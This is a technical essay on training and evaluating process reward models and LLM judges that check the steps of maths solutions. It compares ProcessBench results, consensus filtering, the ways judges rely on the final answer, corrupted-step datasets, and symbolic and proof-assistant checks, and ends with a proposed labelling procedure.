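Suppose a PRM is used to choose between two solutions to the pencil problem. One writes 96 − 24 = 74 but still gives the correct answer, 7. The other does the arithmetic correctly but rounds up at the end and answers 8. A PRM that judges steps well might give the 74 a low score but miss the rounding error, and so pick the wrong answer. A PRM that predicts success might give the 74 a high score, because the teacher still ends up with seven full bags, and so pick the right answer without detecting the arithmetic error.

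Zhang and colleagues measured how often each PRM identified the error in the 521 *ProcessBench* solutions that have a right answer but an invalid step. They then averaged the rates for the four problem sets, which gives the seven GSM8K solutions as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. A single GSM8K solution can therefore move the average by 3.6 points. The last column below weights every solution equally.

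| PRM | Average of the four sets | All 521 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen base model, trained on *Math-Shepherd* data | 3.8% | 4% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.9% | 14% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 27.8% | 17% |
| Qwen base model, trained on PRM800K | 38.2% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 53.9% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 58.1% | 66% |

The last two are the PRMs the team eventually released. Every other open PRM it tested averaged below 50%. Among the PRMs trained on the three kinds of label, those that found more of these errors did worse at choosing answers.

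Zhang and colleagues also found that four of the open PRMs each gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually states the answer, so these PRMs seem to work partly as answer checkers. The team's own models scored the final step lowest much less often.

The tests do disagree, but the best-of-eight result is weaker evidence than the ranking suggests. Rollout labels beat human labels by one point on average, and about two thirds of that comes from Minerva Math alone, where rollout labels scored 41.9% and human labels 37.1%. On OlympiadBench, human labels were slightly ahead. However, the team scored each solution by multiplying its step scores, which doesn't suit a PRM trained on rollouts, so the test may understate how well rollout labels work for choosing answers.

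### Keeping solutions on which judge and rollouts agree

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods in what they call consensus filtering. They kept a solution only if the judge's labels and the rollout labels had the first error at the same step, or if neither had an error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained. A PRM trained on them did much better on *ProcessBench* than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

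The filter also affected the choice between hard and soft labels. The two gave similar results on 3 million solutions, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering reduced the set to 1.5 million. This is probably because a hard label in the filtered set has to match the judge's verdict, while a soft label still contains the completer's success rate.

This differs from the results for OmegaPRM, where soft labels worked better, and *Math-Shepherd*, where the choice hardly mattered. Neither project filtered its labels with a judge. The advice to accept a step after a single success also comes from experiments without this filter, and from natural solutions whose steps are mostly valid. It doesn't carry over to deliberately altered steps, most of which are wrong.

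For the released PRMs, the team started from about 500,000 problems with six to eight solutions each and applied the same filter. The 7-billion-parameter version reached an F1 score of 73.5, and the 72-billion-parameter version 78.3. The judge that had helped label the PRMs' training data scored 61.2 when the team prompted it to find the errors itself. Both PRMs also beat majority voting at choosing answers, scoring 67.6% and 69.3%.

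It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the filter. On the 860,000 solutions, the filter raised the score from 40.1 to roughly the judge's score of 46.5. In an earlier trial with a collection about the same size as the final one, unfiltered hard labels gave 40.2, 33 points below the released model of the same size. The larger collection mixed solutions from several Qwen models, which may have made the filter more useful.

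### Critics since early 2025

All these figures date from January 2025. Even then, the best critic in Zhang and colleagues' comparison was a prompted commercial model, OpenAI's o1-mini, with an F1 score of 87.9, well above that of their best PRM. Prompted open models soon overtook the PRMs too. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) prompted a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that had not been trained as a critic. Its F1 score was 75.5 when it read a whole solution at once and 78.6 when it judged each step separately, without seeing later steps. A majority vote over eight judgments of each step raised the score to 82.8, above that of the 72-billion-parameter PRM.

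Published comparisons have changed more slowly than the models. *GPRM* (November 2026) still lists o1-mini and GPT-4o as commercial judges on *ProcessBench*, with GPT-4o scoring 61.9. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) found that the Qwen PRM was still the strongest overall in its comparison, and that a PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels did very badly.

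Other work has found substitutes for rollouts. The method in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) aims to reward steps that move a model towards the reference answer. It beat rollout labels on every part of *ProcessBench*. The PRM in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* was trained without step labels and beat a prompted judge by 8 F1 points on GSM8K and 14 on OlympiadBench.

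A critic can score well on *ProcessBench* partly by relying on the final answer, because more than three quarters of the benchmark's flawed solutions have a wrong one. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun and colleagues removed this clue by using solutions with invalid reasoning but right answers. They tested PRMs as well as the general models described earlier. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers, but only 67.8% of those with right answers. It caught 49% of the solutions whose flaw was a deleted step. It also rejected about 21% of the sound solutions.

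The general models show a similar gap. All nine marked down at least 97.4% of flawed solutions with wrong answers, but one of them, GPT-5, caught about half of those with right answers. One flawed solution claimed that a collection of 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, must contain 20 trucks by a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with a derivation, *t* + 2*t* = 60, that the student never wrote. The verdict is more defensible than it sounds because the solution does mention that 20 and its double make 60, but the grader supplied the missing argument.

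### Corrupting the steps and the answer separately

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* tests judges within CoT-Pass@*k*, a published measure of reasoning ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* solutions has the right answer. CoT-Pass@*k* counts a solution only if its answer is right and a judge approves its reasoning. The judge is instructed to focus on the reasoning more than the answer and to look for errors even when the answer is correct.

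The 720 correct solutions mentioned earlier came from two small Qwen3.5 models and covered five sets of problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program made four altered versions of each. The judges were DeepSeek's V4-Flash, Qwen3.6, and R1-distill, the 8-billion-parameter model that the creators of CoT-Pass@*k* had used. Each judge read every version three times, and the majority verdict counted. These are the shares accepted:

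| Version | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter deleted, answer kept | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer put in throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The last two rows show that V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted solutions more often when the wrong answer replaced the right one throughout than when only the last line changed, even though replacing it throughout damages more of the mathematics. Both models seem to have given more weight to whether the steps agreed with the answer than to whether the steps were correct. Near misses were accepted most often. When the wrong answer was used throughout, Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of answers within 1% of the true value and 26% of those more than twice the true value.

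R1-distill, by contrast, accepted most wrong answers, and its three readings of the same unaltered solution disagreed 22% of the time, so its verdicts seem generally unreliable rather than tied to the answer.

The audit may overstate how often the judges miss errors in intermediate steps. Nobody checked by hand whether each changed number affects later steps, and an error in a side remark matters less than one that breaks the derivation. The judges also didn't include any leading lab's strongest model. But the edits included many numbers of different sizes, and the judges missed errors at every size.

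With 64 solutions per problem, CoT-Pass@*k* was on average 19.7 points below Pass@*k* for an older generation of models, but only 4.1 points below it for newer ones. The newer models' reasoning may be better, but CoT-Pass@*k* can't establish that when its judges miss inserted errors.

### Rejecting valid but unusual steps

A judge can also err in the opposite direction. Mazdarani and Toxtli asked three open models separate questions about each solution to a linear equation: whether the final answer is right, whether every step is valid, and which step is the first invalid one. A program computed the correct labels with exact arithmetic, so the labels don't depend on another model's judgment.

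Each model was tested on 1,080 solutions that took the usual route and 1,080 that took an unusual one. Some of the unusual solutions take simple detours, such as doubling both sides. Others square both sides or multiply by an expression containing *x*, which can create false roots. The program counted such a step as valid only if the solution later checked every candidate root in the original equation.

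On the usual route, the models identified the first error, or correctly reported none, in 86% to 98% of cases. On the unusual one, they managed 14% to 24%. The rejection rates explain the drop:

| Model | Valid solutions rejected | Rejected: error leads to a wrong answer | Rejected: error, but right answer restored | First error correct, all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 75.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 24.1% |
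| Qwen3-14B | 83.9% | 68.1% | 73.9% | 14.4% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 85.3% | 91.4% | 84.2% | 19.8% |

Two of the three models rejected valid detours more often than invalid ones. Such a judge rejects anything unfamiliar, but if tested only on flawed solutions, it would appear to catch about 70% of errors. Answers in the wrong format also count as mistakes, so these rates may be slightly too high or too low. For corrupted solutions, a judge's rejection of a harmless edit is especially misleading because it seems to confirm that the editor introduced an error.

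When Mazdarani and Toxtli took a majority vote over seven responses, the share of unusual solutions that GPT-OSS correctly judged as valid or invalid fell from 54% to 31%. They took separate votes on whether each solution was valid and whether it had an invalid step, and the results contradicted each other. GPT-OSS approved only 19% of the valid solutions but reported no invalid step in 96% of them. Voting helped the critic in *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute* because many of its mistakes varied between attempts, but voting can't correct a mistake that a model makes nearly every time.

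Training helped more, though not reliably. After training on explanations that Gemini had polished, Phi-4-Reasoning gave the correct first error for 93.7% of the unusual solutions. The same training brought Qwen3-14B to only 36.6%. Simpler training on labels made Phi-4-Reasoning accept nearly every valid solution but miss most errors. The training and test sets used the same six kinds of detour, so even the best result might not extend to other kinds.

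### How often a flag is a real error

When a judge flags a step in a solution with the right final answer, someone has to read the step to know whether the judge is correct. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* reports this check on 90 solutions by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had flagged at least one step in each solution, and the researchers examined the earliest flagged step.

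| What the flagged step contained | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An error that the solution never acknowledged | 32 | 35.6% |
| An error that the solution later corrected openly | 8 | 8.9% |
| Valid reasoning | 21 | 23.3% |
| A plan or a restatement of the problem | 17 | 18.9% |
| Text garbled by the division into steps | 12 | 13.3% |

Of the 90 flags, 40 (44%) marked real errors. One was the false statement that two circles don't meet at the origin, in a solution that still reached the correct slope of the line through their intersection points. One of the false flags marked a plain substitution of *x* = 4 into an expression.

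Nearly a third of the flags fell on steps that made no claim or were garbled, so they did not reflect a judgment about the mathematics. A plan such as "let's break this down" makes no claim that could be wrong. In a garbled step, two equations might run together on one line and look like a single false one. A team could avoid many of these flags by dividing solutions more carefully and telling the judge to skip steps that assert nothing.

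The 44% applies to one small judge, has a standard error of about five percentage points, and depends on how common errors are. Suppose a fifth of the right-answer solutions the team sampled from were flawed. A flag then raised the odds of a flaw from 1:4 to 4:5, a factor of 3.2. In the earlier example of 1,000 edited solutions, 360 of the 460 with right answers were flawed. If the same judge were as good at spotting inserted errors as natural ones, about 92% of its flags on those 460 solutions would be right.

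### When agreement is evidence

Consensus filtering works best when the judge and the rollouts go wrong for different reasons. Suppose the judge mislabels a certain kind of step with probability *j* and the rollouts mislabel it with probability *c*. If their mistakes are independent, the share of wrong labels among the steps on which they agree is

*jc* / (*jc* + (1 − *j*)(1 − *c*)).

This is lower than *j* only if *c* is below one half. The table shows three invented cases.

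| Step | Judge wrong | Rollouts wrong | Kept | Wrong among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, on a hard problem | 10% | 40% | 58% | 7% |
| Invalid, seldom repaired | 30% | 10% | 66% | 5% |
| Invalid, often repaired | 30% | 90% | 34% | 79% |

Keeping only the labels on which the judge and the rollouts agree is a good way to remove false alarms, because judges tend to object to unfamiliar steps while rollouts tend to fail on hard problems, and these needn't coincide. The filter also helps with errors that the completer rarely repairs. But when the completer usually repairs an error, the filter discards most of the cases where the judge caught it and keeps most of those where the judge missed it. For such errors, it would be better to use the judge alone.

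Assuming that rollouts and the judge miss errors independently is optimistic for solutions with right answers. In the second row, the share of wrong labels would rise from 5% to 12.5% if the rollouts missed only errors that the judge also missed. This overlap is likely for an absorbed error such as 96 − 24 = 74. Rollouts succeed because the mistake doesn't change the final answer, and a judge that solves the problem itself approves the solution because the final answer matches its own.

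Sun and colleagues tested how much the answer matters to such verdicts. They took flawed solutions that four open models had passed, added 1 to the final answer and left the reasoning unchanged. Between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model. Sun and colleagues also suggest that rollout labels pass this bias on to PRMs, because a strong completer can fill in a missing step or reorder shuffled ones. They haven't tested that explanation by training PRMs on different labels.

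The filtered Qwen PRMs found more than half of the errors in *ProcessBench* solutions with right answers, so the problem is only partial. Their training data probably contained few such errors, because the filter drops a solution when the judge finds an error and the rollouts don't. They presumably learned to recognize invalid steps mainly from solutions with wrong answers.

Agreement between two judges has the same weakness, because judges that all base their verdicts on the final answer will agree whether or not they check the steps. The paper that introduced CoT-Pass@*k* supported its choice of judge by showing that it agreed with larger ones. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* recommends testing the judge more directly, by giving it several hundred solutions with corrupted steps and correct answers and seeing whether it approves fewer of them.

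## Confirming that the altered step is invalid

With a corrupted solution, the team already knows the original step, the intended error and its position, so it only needs to check whether the altered step follows from the problem and the steps before it. A judge reading an ordinary solution has to search every step for an error that may not exist.

The narrower question seems easier for models too. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* tests gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on both tasks in research-level mathematics. The model's AUROC was 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged one proposed error at a time. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a random flawed case a more suspicious score than a random sound one, so guessing scores 0.5. The two scores cover different sets of cases, since one solution can have several proposed errors, but the gap is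 large.

### Proving that a conclusion doesn't follow

In formal logic, a program can settle the question. Chi and Wang build their corrupted chains in five stages:

1. They start from a target conclusion and work backwards through a pool of rule templates to a set of basic facts. A symbolic prover confirms each step.
2. They choose a step *k* and insert a type of error that fits the rule at that step.
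3. They add the wrong conclusion to the known facts, and the prover recomputes every later step.
4. The prover tests whether the wrong conclusion follows from the original facts and the steps before *k*. If it does, they discard the chain.
5. They turn the correct and corrupted chains into prose, with the same names and background story in both.

One of their chains, about a person called London, ends with a rule that London either grew up near a coast or learned to navigate by sound, but not both. The chain has already shown that the first is false, so the second must be true. The corrupted step makes the second false too, which doesn't follow from anything earlier. In the pencil problem, the same test would keep 96 − 24 = 74 and discard "three quarters of 96 is 72". The proof applies to the symbolic chain, though, so a careless translation in the last stage could still add or remove an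 error.

The training set has 20,000 examples and 11 types of logical error. Just over half confuse "and", "or" and "exactly one of". Others ignore one of a rule's conditions or misapply an "if… then" rule. None involves arithmetic or algebra, and Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may miss errors that occur in open-ended reasoning.

About a fifth of the errors concern the structure of the argument, and for these the prover's test isn't enough. One chain about a baker uses a rule before establishing a fact that the rule needs. The missing fact follows from earlier steps, so the step's conclusion is still derivable and the fourth stage would discard the example. Chi and Wang therefore check the order of the steps. The corrupted baker chain ends with the same conclusion as the correct one. Whether it contains an error depends on how large a jump a single step may make, and readers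 of ordinary mathematics allow many jumps of this size.

Some of these structural errors, 5.9% of the whole training set, just repeat a step. A repeated conclusion follows from the earlier steps, so these edits are harmless by the definition of step-level validity. A team that wants a critic to report only invalid steps should leave them out.

The results on logic are modest. When a PRM trained on this data chose among eight solutions by a Llama model, the average score over seven benchmarks was 0.591, compared with 0.528 when the untrained model chose. With a Qwen model, the average rose from 0.567 to 0.615. The paper gives an average of 0.574 for a majority vote among the Llama solutions, but its seven scores for that vote average 0.609, which is higher than the PRM's 0.591.

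The data also helped a little with mathematics. On *ProcessBench*, the Llama model's F1 score rose from 4.1 to 10.0 after training on 5,000 examples and to 19.2 after 20,000. But certainty about the labels didn't make up for training on a different kind of error, and the score stayed far below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues reached with human labels and a different base model.

### Checking the equations

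Ordinary mathematics seldom comes with a fixed set of rules, but a program can at least extract each equation and check whether it is true. This table compares that check with the other two checks on the pencil alterations. The last row is a new case, in which step 3 subtracts the wrong number but does the arithmetic correctly.

| Alteration | Altered step | Equation true? | Step follows? | Final answer right? |
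|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propagated error | 12 × 8 = 112 | no | no | no |
| Absorbed error | 96 − 24 = 74 | no | no | yes |
| Repaired error | 12 × 8 = 112 | no | no | yes |
| Harmless edit | three quarters of 96 is 72 | yes | yes | yes |
| Wrong number subtracted | 96 − 20 = 76 | yes | no | yes |

For the first four alterations, checking the equation gives the same result as checking whether the step follows. The fifth passes both the equation check and the answer check, since 76 pencils also fill 7 bags. To reject it, a checker has to know that the teacher gave away 24 pencils.

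Errors with true equations are common in practice. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, used a computer algebra program to test the equations in 1,068 wrong solutions to GSM8K problems. Only 32.9% of the solutions contained a false equation that the program could locate. In almost half of all the failures, the model had followed a wrong plan or misread the question and then calculated correctly. On the problem about the woman who sells her ducks' eggs, for example, it wrote:

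16 × 3 = 48
48 − 3 = 45
45 − 4 = 41
2 × 41 = 82

Every line is true, but the correct answer is $18. The first line multiplies the number of eggs by the number she eats.

These solutions came from Llama 2 7B, an old model that solved only 28% of the test problems, so a stronger model would probably fail in other ways. The share is also a poor guide to inserted errors, because the editor decides what kind to insert. If an editor changes only the arithmetic, an equation check should confirm nearly every real error. But training on those errors alone would prepare a critic for a small part of what this model got wrong. Only about 16% of the model's failures had a false equation in a later step but none in the first, which is the pattern an arithmetic edit to a later step produces.

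A false equation isn't quite proof of an error either. Hegde notes that the program can't distinguish equations the writer asserts from those they suppose or later retract.

Hegde's other test changes the numbers in the problem. It traces each number in a solution back to the question or to an earlier result, which turns the solution into a program that can run on new quantities. Across 1,500 solutions, the correct ones gave the right answer to the changed question 77.9% of the time, and the wrong ones did so 7.2% of the time. For a corrupted solution, running the original steps on the new quantities gives the value the altered step should produce.

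Changing the quantities in a problem can expose a step that reaches the right number by invalid reasoning. Suppose an editor replaces step 2 of the pencil solution with "there are 12 boxes, so she gives away 12 + 12 = 24". The equation is true and 24 is the right number. If each box held 4 pencils instead of 8, the original step would give 12, but the altered one would still give 24. Changing the number of boxes to 20 wouldn't reveal the error, because both versions would give 40, so it's worth changing more than one quantity.

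### Translating a step into formal mathematics

Proof assistants such as Lean, which check formal proofs by computer, can test more than equations, but each step must first be translated from prose, usually by a model. Cornish and colleagues built *FaithformBench* to test whether these translations preserve errors. They took 12,784 steps from solutions that people had marked as correct and made a false version of each. Eight models translated both versions, and a ninth tried to prove or disprove each translation.

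All four models that specialize in such translation often corrected the error while translating. One was given the false claim that 2 × 54 = 118 and wrote a formal statement with the correct product, 108. General models did this less often, but their translations could also hide the error. When Claude Opus 4.7 was given the claim that a customer's change equals the amount paid plus the cost, it made that claim an assumption of the formal statement, so Lean accepted the conclusion immediately. In both cases, a proof of the translation would make the altered step look valid.

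The opposite mistake also occurs. One translator left out a condition on three numbers, which turned a valid step into a false statement.

Having the original step helps guard against translation errors. A team can translate both versions and confirm an error only if the prover proves the original and refutes the altered one. This test rejects cases where the translator silently corrects the error, since both versions will be provable, and cases where it drops an essential condition and both versions become refutable, as may happen.

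Lean tests whether a conclusion follows from the premises by any route, so it can't assess the reason the writer gave. If a writer concludes that *n*² + *n* is always even because it is even for *n* = 1, 2 and 3, the prover can find its own proof and accept the statement. Somebody still has to read the argument to catch errors of justification.

### How datasets screen their insertions

Most published datasets rely on people or models to do that reading. Song and colleagues asked their inspectors whether each modified solution was reasonable, meaning that it looked plausible, was definitely wrong, and contained the intended type of error. Fewer than 8% of the sampled modifications failed, and these may include real errors of the wrong type.

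The position of an error also needs checking. In one published example, GPT-4o inserted a detour into the calculation of a product of cosines. The labels mark steps 8 to 15 as wrong because the detour uses a formula for the sum of two sines, which doesn't help. But the formula is true, and the solution applies it correctly at first. The first false statement comes in step 12, which replaces cos(π/8) with 1. The solution then abandons the detour and reaches the right answer. A critic that correctly reported step 12 as the first error would be marked wrong, because the labels put the first error at step 8.

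The benchmark also contains 758 examples, about 12% of the total, that test whether a PRM notices redundant steps. Song and colleagues acknowledge that such steps don't affect correctness. These examples are useful, but they need a separate label.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a model to screen the corrupted solutions in *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*. They began with solutions that had the right answer and in which GPT-4o had found no faulty step, then had GPT-4o insert errors of 20 types. After removing badly formatted results, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro check that each solution looked plausible but contained a flaw of the intended type. It accepted 92.7%, which left 2,995 solutions.

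Three volunteers applied the same criteria to a tenth of the data and agreed with Gemini 93.3% of the time. This figure alone doesn't show that the filter catches bad insertions, because most of the insertions were good. If people would accept 93% of them, a filter that accepted everything would also agree with people 93% of the time. A better test would measure how many of the bad insertions the filter caught.

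Cornish and colleagues had an even higher pass rate. Three models compared each altered step with the original, worked out the truth themselves, and judged 97.8% of the alterations effective on average. Failures were more common on the harder problem sets, where it seems more difficult to make a statement false with a subtle change. Four annotators then checked 219 alterations and agreed with one of the judges, GPT-5.2, on 95.9%. In seven of the nine disagreements, GPT-5.2 had rejected an alteration that the annotator accepted, so the judges may have been slightly too strict.

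Before altering anything, the team set aside the 15% of steps that only introduced notation, such as "let *x* = 5", because they made no claim that could be false. The team also told the judges to reject an alteration if the step's claim was still true, even when the reasoning was flawed. This rule removes harmless edits, but it also removes errors in reasoning that leave the claim true.

The team also tried altering the steps with a program that changes numbers, swaps operators or inserts "not". This takes little effort and is repeatable, but the altered step is sometimes still true, as when "17 is odd" becomes "13 is odd".

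The most detailed checklist comes from a different field. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, inserted errors into 74 research papers to see whether automated reviewers would find them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered four questions about each edit:

- Does the edited passage make sense when read alone?
- Is there any evidence against which to judge the change?
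- Does the change contradict that evidence?
- Is the change only a typo or a matter of style?

Each edit had to receive a yes on the first three questions and a no on the last. The second question is the least obvious but very useful for mathematics. If a proof chooses *ε* = 0.1 and an editor changes this to 0.2, the new choice is an error only if something in the proof requires a smaller value.

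Of 3,670 edits, 3,577 passed simple format checks, and 3,365 remained after the checklist and the removal of duplicates. One of the researchers then inspected 40 of these and found 33 clear errors, 5 ambiguous cases and 2 that weren't errors. Because the sample was small, the true share of clear errors could be anywhere from about 68% to 91%. Even so, the researcher doubted a larger share of the edits than the checklist had removed. Some of the problems were mechanical, such as an edit that left a number with two exponents, and others were claims that nothing in the paper clearly contradicted.

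All of these filters accept far more insertions than the paired rollout rule in *SPC*, which also discards errors that the solver can repair.

### Errors that are real but minor

A confirmed error may still be too small to invalidate a solution. If the pencil solution included a false aside that 24 pencils fill 4 boxes, its argument for 7 bags would still hold. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* describes a verifier that makes this distinction. One part proposes possible errors, and another, called the validator, labels each one "not real", "minor" or "substantial". The verifier rejects a solution only for a substantial error.

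Training the validator requires labels for the proposed errors. If a solution is valid, every error proposed for it counts as not substantial. If it is invalid, a model with access to the reference answer judges each proposed error five times. An error counts as substantial if the model judges it so at least three times. Otherwise, the researchers discard it rather than label it not substantial, because the model may only have been unsure.

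If the five judgments were independent, an error with an 80% chance of being judged substantial each time would pass the vote 94% of the time, and one with a 30% chance would pass 16% of the time. Voting therefore removes most occasional misjudgments.

Training on these labels improved the verifier. On a set of competition problems, with a threshold that rejected at most 5% of valid solutions, it rejected 70.4% of invalid solutions before training and 89.6% after. Voting on whole solutions rejected 38.4%.

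For corrupted solutions, severity should be a second label, not a condition for keeping the example. The step 96 − 24 = 74 is invalid even if a grader would forgive it. Dropping every minor error would remove many absorbed errors, which are among the hardest to collect. What counts as minor also depends on the purpose, since a slip that is acceptable in a proof sketch could be serious in an engineering calculation.

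### A combined procedure

None of these checks is enough alone, but a team can use them in sequence, resolving the easy cases with the checks that take the least effort so that people review only a small share of the data.

The steps of the original solution should be checked before the edit, because if one is already invalid, the first error may come before the altered step. A correct final answer doesn't rule this out, since *ProcessBench* contains solutions that reach the right answer through invalid steps. After the edit, a program should compare the two texts and list every change, because an editor told to corrupt step 3 may also have changed step 2.

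The next check is symbolic. It gives strong evidence of an error if it finds a false equation, or if a prover proves the translation of the original step and refutes the translation of the altered one. An altered step that passes may still be invalid.

A judge then compares the remaining altered steps with the originals. It should see the problem, the earlier steps and both versions of the altered step, but not the later steps or the final answer, since judges tend to rely on the answer. It has to decide whether the two versions mean the same thing and, if not, whether the new one still follows from the problem and earlier steps. The second decision is essential because a different step may be equally valid. The judge should also identify the error, so the team can compare it with the intended one.

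A judge that knows a step was altered may expect to find a mistake. To measure this, the team can mix in edits that leave the step valid, such as "three quarters of 96 is 72", and count how many the judge rejects. Mazdarani and Toxtli found that some models reject most valid but unusual steps, and a judge like that would call almost any altered step invalid.

In the earlier example, 900 of the 1,000 edits were real errors and 100 were harmless. Suppose the symbolic check confirms 500 of the errors and the judge reviews the other 500 edits. If the judge flags 90% of the remaining 400 errors and 10% of the harmless edits, the team gets 870 error labels, of which 10 (1.1%) are wrong, compared with 540 labels from keeping only solutions with wrong answers. If the judge instead flags 80% of the harmless edits, 80 of 940 labels (8.5%) are wrong.

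In the better case, 130 edits are left over. Labeling them valid would be a mistake because 40 contain errors the judge missed. The team can discard all 130 or pass them to a person, since the original solutions already supply valid examples.

Rollouts can provide supporting evidence. If a solver succeeds much less often when it continues from the altered step than from the original, the change probably damaged the solution, but rollouts alone can't show whether the altered step is valid. A team should use rollouts to choose which cases people read first, without requiring the results to match the judge's verdict.

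The dataset should have a separate field for whether the final answer matches the key. A match doesn't change the step's label, but recording it lets the team count flawed solutions with correct answers and make sure that both training and test data include enough of them. Without such examples, a critic can get its verdicts right by checking only the answer.

Finally, people should read a random sample of the accepted edits and another of the rejected ones. The first sample estimates the share of wrong error labels, and the second shows which real errors the procedure wrongly rejects. Both should cover every type of error and level of difficulty, since harmless edits seem to be more common on hard problems. If readers find no wrong labels among 200 accepted edits, the true rate is probably below 1.5%. If they find six, it is probably between about 1.4% and 6.4%. Readers will sometimes disagree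 about how much justification a step needs, and the team should leave those edits out of a test set because a critic could reasonably give either verdict.
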